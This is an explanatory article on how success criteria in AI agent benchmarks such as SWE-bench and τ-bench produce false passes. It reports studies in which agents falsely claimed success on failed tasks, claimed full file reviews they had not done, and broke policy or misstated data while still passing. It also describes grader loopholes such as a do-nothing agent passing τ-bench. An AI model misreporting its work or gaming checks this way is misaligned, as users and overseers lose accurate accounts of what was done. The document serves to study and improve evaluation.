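# Success Criteria in Agent Evaluation: When They Are Too Simple and When They Are Too Complex

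## What a success criterion is and how it can err

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a search function, a command line or an airline's booking system. Developers and researchers measure agents by counting how many tasks they complete, which requires a success criterion, a rule for deciding which attempts count as having done the task. The rule is simple for a multiple-choice question, which has one right answer. An agent's work may instead result in a rewritten program, or an altered database and a long conversation, and the evaluator has to decide beforehand which features of the result matter. A rule that is too simple passes attempts that failed in important ways, while one that is too complex can reject correct work or produce a number that nobody can interpret.

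A model cannot book a flight or edit a file by itself. The scaffold is everything wrapped around it: the prompts, the tools, and the loop that passes each tool result back to the model and asks for the next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that a test of an agent tests scaffold and model together, so a score belongs to the pair. One attempt by an agent at one task is a run. Its log is the full record: messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. (Other authors write "trial" for a run, and "transcript" or "trajectory" for a log.)

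A grader applies the success criterion to a run and returns a verdict. The grader may be code, a person or a second language model, known as a model judge. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid answers whose form its programmer did not foresee. A model judge can grade free text, but its verdicts on the same run can vary and need to be checked against human verdicts. Human experts set the standard for the other graders, but they are slow and expensive.

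An outcome criterion applies only to the final state or answer, while a process criterion applies to how the agent got there. The distinction matters because agents sometimes describe their own work wrongly. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends a conversation by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### From a question to a score

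Suppose an airline wants to know whether it can leave refund requests to an agent. The evaluator turns this question into a task in which a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks for a refund. The airline's written policy forbids the refund, so the booking should remain unchanged. The evaluator then picks a criterion (the booking record at the end must equal the record at the start) and writes a script that compares the two records. Finally, the evaluator runs the agent on this task and many others and reports the share of runs that the script accepted.

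The airline's question goes through four steps before it becomes a percentage, and each can distort it. The task covers one rule out of many. The criterion leaves out what the agent told the customer. The script might also compare a "last opened" timestamp, and so reject an agent that only looked up the booking. The average doesn't show whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones.

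Suppose an agent attempts the refund task four times. In the first run, it looks up the ticket, reads the fare rule, declines the refund and explains why. In the second, it sends no message and calls no tool. In the third, it also calls no tool, but it tells the customer that the money is on its way. In the fourth, it pays the refund. A working script rejects only the fourth run, because the booking changes only in that run. It accepts the second run even though the agent did nothing. It also accepts the third, which is a corrupt success, meaning that the final state is right but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the user on the way.

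The task is invented, but there are similar tasks in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with graders, for comparing agents). Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

### False passes and false failures

The grader's verdict and the truth about a run can combine in four ways.

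| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Task properly done | Correct pass: the agent declines the refund and explains the fare rule | False failure: the agent does the same, but the script objects to a changed timestamp |
| Task not properly done | False pass: the agent does nothing and the booking stays as it was | Correct failure: the agent pays the refund |

Sorting runs into the rows requires judging, independently of the grader, whether the task was "properly done", and reasonable people can differ on that. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a flight-booking task and reached a better solution for the customer, but failed the task as written. The customer would call that a false failure, though the airline that wrote the policy might not.

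Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for people who design or use benchmarks, around two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader's verdict correctly shows whether the agent did the task. When both hold, the grader passes an agent if and only if it has the ability. Each condition can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent without the ability do the task, or when a broken tool keeps an able agent from doing it. Outcome validity fails when the grader passes an agent that didn't do the task or rejects one that did.

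How a fault is classified depends on how the task is defined. Zhu and colleagues first present the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, since it passes without knowing any ticketing rules. Later in the same paper they list it under the outcome checks, and their project site, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench 100 points for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. If the task is "leave the booking unchanged", the agent did it, and the task was a poor test. But the agent failed if the task is "handle this customer's request correctly", and the passing verdict was wrong. An airline cares about the customer's request, so the do-nothing agent's run counts as a false pass.

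Both errors feed into the reported score. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent truly does the task, a the share of bad runs that the grader accepts, and f the share of good runs that it rejects. Then:

reported score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × a

If a and f are both 10%, an agent that truly succeeds in 10% of its runs scores 18%, and one that succeeds in 90% scores 82%. An agent that succeeds in 50% scores exactly 50% because the errors cancel, although a tenth of the verdicts are wrong. False passes therefore inflate the scores of weak agents most, and false failures lower scores more as agents improve. Because scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) raises the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models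 or from the dataset.

### How SWE-bench and τ-bench grade a run

The original *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request that a programmer resolved with a code change that came with tests. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the change, but not the tests. The grader then applies the agent's edits and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and must now pass. The second group, called regression tests, passed before and must still pass, which checks that the edits did not break other parts of the code. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

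Running tests on a model's code is a better way to judge it than the older practice of comparing it with the text of a known answer, because many different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval set of programming problems, made this argument.

The way SWE-bench was built also prevents an agent from passing by doing nothing, a protection the refund task lacks. Jimenez and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests before and after the human programmer's repair, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The human repair serves as a reference solution, a known correct solution that shows the task can be done and graded. The unrepaired code always fails, so an agent that leaves it unchanged scores zero. In the refund task, the correct final state is the same as the starting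 state, so a check on the booking alone cannot distinguish an agent that correctly refuses from one that does nothing.

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks, after three engineers had independently reviewed each candidate. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

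τ-bench, which the agent company Sierra launched in June 2024, grades conversations. A language model plays the customer, following instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. In the airline part, by the count of Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, there are 50 tasks, and the database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

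When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the state it should be in and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer should have received. A run passes only if both checks succeed. Neither check directly tests whether the agent followed the policy, so breaking a rule fails the run only if it leaves a wrong entry in the database or required information missing from the messages. When the agent should refuse the request and the task lists no required information, an agent that does nothing passes both checks.

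The simulated customer can also cause errors. Barres and colleagues measured an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with critical errors in 12%. An agent can then fail because the customer asked for the wrong thing, and rewording the criterion would not fix that. The answer key can also be at fault. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page at Princeton University, reports known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

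τ²-bench, the benchmark's 2025 successor by Barres and colleagues, offers a wider choice of checks. Each task uses some subset of three kinds: facts about the final state (the customer's phone has service again), statements about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), and required tool calls. The new telephone-support tasks check only facts about the final state. Barres and colleagues verified that each of these tasks stays unsolved until every step of the solution has been completed, so an idle agent cannot pass.

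Sierra has kept the emphasis on outcomes in a later version of the benchmark. The announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, lists fixes to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in the older parts. It also describes new banking tasks in which success means making the right changes to the database, however convincing the conversation sounds.

### What "simple" and "complex" can mean

People who call a criterion too simple or too complex may be talking about its coverage, its detail or the way its parts combine. These vary independently.

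Coverage is how much of the goal the criterion checks. "The booking is unchanged" covers a small part of handling a refund request. Adding "the agent told the customer that the fare is non-refundable" increases the coverage.

Detail is how specifically the criterion defines what counts as success. An evaluator could require the exact sentence "Your fare is non-refundable." This would cover no more of the goal, but an agent that wrote "I'm afraid we can't give money back on this fare" would fail.

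An evaluator can combine a criterion's parts into one result by requiring every part to hold, or by awarding points for each part and adding them up.

SWE-bench combines test results by a very simple rule into a single verdict, resolved or not, but that verdict can depend on many tests. Jimenez and colleagues report an average of 120.8 tests per task and a maximum of 9,459. The issue report that the agent reads averages 195 words, so the tests inevitably check details that the report leaves open.

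OpenAI's audit describes a case from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had asked for a companion program, which draws diagrams of code, to take account of type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the request never mentions. An agent that does the job properly but gives its function another name fails at the import, before any test of behaviour runs. OpenAI calls such tests "narrow" because they enforce incidental details of one implementation. It calls tests "wide" if they check functionality that the task description never mentioned and that the agent had no way of knowing about.

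SWE-bench Verified can also cover too little. Zhu and colleagues point out that its tests sometimes miss important edge cases, so a wrong repair can pass. A criterion can require a particular function name and still miss a bug, so advice to make it stricter or looser is poor until one knows which of its properties is at fault.

Anthropic distinguishes two ways to combine the parts of a criterion, binary scoring, in which every grader must pass the run, and weighted scoring, in which the combined score must reach a threshold. It also allows hybrids. Weighted schemes often use a rubric, a list of separately judged requirements that together give a score. They can award partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for a task done in part. A gate is a condition a run must meet to count, whatever else it did well.

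*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines most of these techniques. It has 100 programming tasks, each with its own weighted criteria for partial credit, plus gates for anything a project's maintainer would reject. Before release, Pigott calibrated every task so that the reference solution scores 1.0, while the untouched code and a change with no effect both score 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions that the grader must classify correctly.

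The richer scheme's scores are harder to interpret. On SWE-bench, 67% means that the agent resolved 67% of the tasks. The best model in Pigott's tests, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, but because tasks earn partial credit, readers cannot tell from that score what share of the tasks it finished.

### One run or several

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, because language models produce their output partly at random. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and summarise the results with two measures, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

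If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ. Two agents can have the same one-run pass rate of 80% in different ways. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One-run pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
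| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

An airline could find out which requests agent B fails on and send those to its staff. It couldn't do this with agent A, which might mishandle any request on any day. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two agents can be equally accurate even though one always fails the same tasks and the other's failures are unpredictable.

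They propose a measure of outcome consistency, which for one task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 minus the ratio of the result's variance, p(1 − p), to its maximum of 1/4. The average over tasks is 0.36 for agent A and 1 for agent B. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside a pass rate.

In practice nobody knows p, and the evaluator has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* gives the standard method for pass@k. Make n attempts at the task, with n larger than k, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

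pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The HumanEval experiments used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100. The same reasoning gives pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs, this formula gives a pass^5 of 22%, while raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%. This shortcut overstates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

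Which measure to report depends on the use. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as when a programmer can try several proposed fixes and keep the one that works. It recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the right answer every time. Current agents are still often inconsistent. Pigott ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

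Repetition also compounds the grader's errors. Suppose an agent never does the task, and a model judge wrongly accepts one run in ten, independently each time. The agent's pass@10 is then about 65%. A flawless agent whose grader wrongly rejects one run in twenty has a pass^10 of about 60%. A fault in the criterion itself, by contrast, affects every run in the same way, so further runs will not expose it. The idle agent, for example, passes the refund task ten times out of ten.

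## Passing the check without doing the task

The idle agent is an extreme case of a common fault. An evaluator picks an easily checked feature of the finished task, and some runs have that feature even though the agent hasn't done the task. Researchers have measured how often this happens in customer service, web browsing and especially programming.

### Empty replies and a wrong sum

The idle agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the designers deliberately made that share impossible, to see whether the agent would refuse, and an empty conversation satisfies both of the grader's checks in all of them. In the retail set, only 6% of tasks are impossible, and Zhu and colleagues found that the idle agent passes 6% of the set.

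An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o could look up bookings and talk to customers, but it passed only 35% of the airline tasks. This score doesn't mean it was less useful than an agent that does nothing, because it may have completed bookings that the idle agent never could and lost points by granting requests it should have refused. The score alone doesn't show which tasks it passed or failed.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The extra passes come from a few tasks that do require information, because the grader only checks that the right text appears somewhere in the messages. Requiring the word "non-refundable" in the refund task would make the idle agent fail, but an agent that recited every fare rule would still pass.

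Running a trivial agent takes little effort and exposes both faults, yet few benchmark developers do it. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, was published with a comparable result, which was for a search engine.

In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, a model judge accepted a wrong answer to a question about how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, without giving a total. To grade the reply correctly, the judge had to add the two figures and compare 53 with 63. Nobody has shown why it failed to do this, but the reply did look like a correct answer, with both parts of the journey in the right order and in minutes. A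 script that searched for "63" would have rejected the reply, but it would also reject a correct answer written as "an hour and three minutes".

The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks where the correct response is that no answer exists. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these errors, together with loose text matching, inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Tests that exercise part of the program

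A program's tests check only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve through pairs of x and y values failed when some values were missing. The test for the repair deletes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's repair removed the missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. This repair passed because the lengths always match in the test. A user whose data lacked a single y value would get the error.

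*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in Django, a Python web framework. The tests check the output of a function that makes text safe to display, but never run the code that later processes web addresses in that text. A repair therefore passes even if it omits the necessary change to that code.

Such gaps can greatly change a benchmark's results. KernelBench grades code for graphics processors by running it on random numbers, but its grader did not vary the input's shape or memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues added tests for these, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

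In CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, agents could pass the check for one type of attack without carrying it out. The attack extracts information from a database by making it pause whenever a guess is right and timing the reply. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even where the database never executed it. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 points until the developers fixed it.

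### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Even tests that caught every bug would cover only part of what a software project's maintainers consider when they decide whether to merge a code change. Maintainers also look for documentation, new tests and readable code.

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared the two standards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, gave 18 real issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each issue had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent used a basic scaffold and could not see the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

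METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, looking for five kinds of failure. They judged that none was ready to merge.

| Failure | Submissions that passed the tests | Submissions that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 of 4 | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 3 of 4 | 89% |
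| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 of 4 | 73% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 2 of 4 | 64% |

The result of zero out of 15 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 11 of the 15 had already failed the tests. Only the other four can show what the tests miss, and zero out of four is compatible with a true rate of mergeable work as high as about 50%. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of those four ready, about a third of the time the original work took. By that rough estimate, the agent's work was useful but unfinished. Both projects also have unusually high standards, and a small private program might not need the documentation or the extra tests.

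In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, in which four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that AI models had written for 95 issues. The five models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had merged years before, and didn't tell the reviewers who had written each patch.

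The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards change, so a rejection doesn't prove a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted maintainer scores and 34.9 points above the unadjusted scores.

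The underlying rates follow from these two gaps. If M is the average acceptance rate before adjustment, then M / 0.68 − M = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so M is about 23%. Out of 100 attempts, roughly 58 passed the tests and 23 satisfied a maintainer. The adjustment raises the number that satisfied a maintainer to about 33.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as they rejected the human ones, and that they never accept bad ones. The 68% baseline comes from just 47 patches and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. Sampling error in the baseline therefore does not account for the whole gap.

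Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. A patch with either of the first two faults is a false pass on any definition of the task. A patch that works but is poorly written is a false pass only if the task is to produce a change the project would accept, rather than just to fix the bug. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

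METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises after getting comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviewers also didn't have the projects' usual automatic checks. METR had asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

The study gives only weak evidence that the gap is widening. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

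These models are now old. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the coding-agent company Cognition, tested newer ones. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

One task was to add a function that would print all of a program's warnings. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, so a test of it would pass, but if a developer later changed where the function prints, the warning would be split between two places. The scores can't be used to update METR's gap, because Lu and colleagues chose difficult tasks and didn't report how many solutions would have passed on tests alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that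 Cognition has since moved its leaderboard to version 2.0.

A maintainer's approval is a broader criterion than a set of tests, but it can also produce false passes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. Rejections are also hard to interpret. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), only 35.7% of rejected submissions showed a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

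### Taking the agent's word for it

The cheapest criterion of all is the agent's own statement that it has finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often that statement is wrong. Advani calls a run a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the final state shows that it didn't. An airline agent might announce a refund of $686 when the database contains no such refund. (In a corrupt success, by contrast, the final state is right.)

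Advani collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, of which 1,730 had failed. In 616 of the failed runs, or 36%, the agent claimed success in its last message. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer over to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and human readers agreed with the labels for 91.5% of a sample of 200.

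The benchmark's true pass rate in these runs was 82%, but an evaluator who believed every claim of success could have reported up to 89%. The gap is this small only because most runs succeeded. GPT-5.2 presented 13% of its failures as successes, the lowest share of any model, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking presented 79%, the highest. Relying on agents' claims would therefore favor some models far more than others.

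The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting, from nearly half in the airline and retail tasks to only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer can check whether the phone works. Advani hypothesizes that such independent checking discourages false claims, but only one set of tasks included it.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping, agents record their own result as "success" or "fail" in a database, so testing their claims doesn't depend on the wording of messages. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded result. Advani left out two agent designs that always record success when they finish, because their reports carry no information. The models in this part of the study were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

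Model judges given the log did not reliably catch false successes. Advani tested five judges with several prompts and measured how often each rated a random false success as more suspect than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Telling it exactly what the task required did not help. The judges relied on confident closing messages and rated honest failures as more suspect than false successes. A simple classifier trained on word patterns did better, at about 0.83 on new tasks, but at a practical setting, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. When an evaluator can inspect the database, as in the refund task, doing so is more reliable than either method.

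Newer models still misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and say what they had covered. The measure was lenient, counting a file as read if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

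| Model (100 runs each) | Read every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

A grader that looked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 as the most honest of these four, although it left more gaps unmentioned than any of the others. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material, while agents that had read every file missed 32%. The rates come from only five scenarios, which the researchers designed to demand thorough reading, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

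### Whether a narrow check still ranks agents correctly

A defender of simple criteria can accept all of this and reply that benchmarks are for comparing models. Even if every score is too high, the best model may still come first. METR says its own results are no reason to stop using benchmarks for comparisons.

A grader that accepts some bad runs can still rank agents correctly. If it never rejects good work, the reported score is s + (1 − s) × a, where s is the true success rate and a is the share of bad runs that the grader accepts. As long as a is the same for every agent and below 100%, the order is correct and only the gaps between scores shrink. If a differs between agents, the order can reverse. Suppose the grader accepts a run whenever the agent claims success. The shares of failures in which Advani found that agents did this ranged from 13% to 79%. An agent that truly succeeds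 in 60% of runs and claims success in 13% of its failures would score 65%. An agent that succeeds in only 50% of runs but claims success in 79% of its failures would score almost 90%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that agents can pass software tests without doing the task. The researchers had a model write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, aimed at code that the official repair affects. The model then wrote plausible but wrong repairs, and the researchers added tests to catch those that still passed. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The tests for a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks showed a similar weakness.

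The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while the runner-up fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and took the lead. Across all 30 agents, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the rankings stayed broadly similar despite the changes at the top. The original top five had been within 2.4 points of each other, and a score near 77% on 500 tasks has a standard error of almost 2 points, so their order was already uncertain.

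The stronger tests also make mistakes. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that these tests had rejected and found that eight were correct. Most of the eight had been rejected for lacking a detail of the official repair that the issue never mentioned. Of 30 patches that the tests had accepted, three were wrong. If the same share of all the rejected patches were correct as in the sample of 60, about 17% of the original passes would be false instead of 20%. These errors may also explain some of the changes in rank.

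So the reply is somewhat convincing for agents that differ widely in ability and fail in similar ways. It is wrong for τ-bench's airline tasks, where the idle agent ranked above one built on GPT-4o. It is also doubtful for a comparison of GPT-5 with the Anthropic models in METR's study, because the tests ignore code quality, on which the models differed. Even a correct ranking wouldn't be enough for the airline to decide whether an agent should handle refunds at all. The airline needs to know how many requests the agent will get wrong, and the top-ranked agent may still get too many wrong.

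## The right result reached in an unacceptable way

A better test would have exposed the faulty seaborn repair. But a corrupt success, such as the refund task with its false promise, ends in the correct final state, so an evaluator can't find the fault by checking that state and has to read the log instead.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades the final database because customers word the same request in many ways and because comparing two databases requires no subjective judgement. The paper warns that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. For example, an agent might pass even though it filed a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

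### How many successes are corrupt

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often τ-bench passes runs that reach the right result in an unacceptable way. They assess each run on four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own result. Efficiency covers time, text processed, tool calls and needless repetition. Interaction quality covers the customer's experience, such as how many messages the customer had to write and whether the agent answered their questions. Procedural integrity is whether the agent's actions and statements agree with the policy and the data it retrieved.

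They take six yes-or-no conditions from the last two axes and count a run only if it meets all six and passes τ-bench's check. (*ST-WebAgentBench*, a 2024 benchmark for web agents, had already introduced a measure that counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking any policy.) Each violation below comes from an airline run that passed τ-bench's check.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
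|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions follow the rules | Mistral offered a $100 certificate to a customer who didn't qualify for one |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent says about the rules is true | Kimi described a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | What the agent says it does matches its tool calls | A customer agreed to a transfer to a human, and Mistral never made it |
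| Data faithfulness | The agent reports retrieved data correctly | Kimi gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight that leaves at 11 p.m. |
| Intent adherence | The agent respects the customer's stated wishes | A customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, and Mistral charged $209 |
| Question fulfilment | The agent answers every direct question or explains why not | GPT-5 transferred a customer without answering the question they had asked |

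In another airline run, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership. It then transferred her to a human colleague, described her as a Gold member in the transfer summary, and asked for an exception. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed, but a colleague who trusted the summary could have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

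Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each retail and airline task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. GPT-5 judged the logs and was given the policy and the task's expected solution. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the original τ-bench score, and the figure after it counts only runs that also met the six conditions.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
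|---|---|---|---|
| Retail success rate | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.68 → 0.16 |
| Corrupt share of retail successes | 27% | 56% | 76% |
| Retail pass^4 | 0.58 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 0.04 | 0.46 → 0.03 |
| Airline success rate | 0.60 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.09 |
| Corrupt share of airline successes | 27% | 38% | 78% |
| Airline pass^4 | 0.44 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.06 | 0.18 → 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the original criterion (0.68 to 0.61) but lower on the stricter one (0.16 to 0.27). GPT-5 stayed in first place, but the share of retail tasks it completed in all four runs fell from 58% to 24%. Its pass@4, the share it completed at least once in four runs, fell only from 0.92 to 0.87, so it could do most of the tasks properly but not reliably.

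The other axes would not have revealed the problem. In the airline tasks, Mistral was the fastest of the three models and answered every question in 99% of its runs, the highest share, yet it reported data correctly in only 45%. Among the airline successes that the judge flagged, GPT-5 most often violated policy through its actions, Kimi most often made false statements about policy, and Mistral most often gave incorrect data.

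### How far to trust the count

These figures depend on a model judge, whose verdicts Cao and colleagues checked. Where the judge had flagged an action as unnecessary or forbidden, they compared the agent's tool calls with the task's list of expected calls. They found an extra call in 60 of the 67 cases flagged as unnecessary and 155 of the 171 flagged as forbidden. This is a weak test, since an extra call can be harmless or part of a good solution that the task's author overlooked. People also read a random sample of 150 verdicts on other kinds of error and agreed with 134. The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had classed as corrupt successes and confirmed 124.

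Without the seven false alarms, GPT-5's corrupt share in the airline tasks would fall only from 27% to 25%, and Mistral's would still be about three quarters. But none of these checks measures how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it judged them too leniently, the 27% figure is too low.

Model judges can miss many safety violations. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that combines code and model judges, gave Gemini 3 Flash the full conversations from more than 2,000 runs, including every tool call, together with the grader's source code. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined grader caught by matching the contents of tool calls against fixed rules. In some cases it justified the agent's behavior.

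Human readers are not fully consistent either. In two runs of the same airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral each told the customer that she couldn't add travel insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues call this a correct refusal by GPT-5 but an invented restriction by Mistral. This inconsistency didn't affect either verdict, because both runs had other violations.

Some of the confirmed cases were not the agent's fault. The simulated customer sometimes agreed to an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to act. The researchers say this explains four of Mistral's 14 execution consistency failures in the airline tasks.

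The count also depends heavily on which rules the evaluator includes. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had a model extract explicit rules from the agent's instructions and check τ²-bench logs against them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect score, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. Its most common violation by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which need not affect the customer. By contrast, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times and then changed the customer's account. A count of runs with "at least one violation" gives both lapses the same weight. The same is true of the gates used by Cao and colleagues, who suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

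The 27% to 78% range therefore comes from testing three models, now about a year old, against one demanding standard. It is strong evidence that τ-bench's check passes many runs an airline would not want, but it doesn't measure how many of those runs would have cost anyone money.

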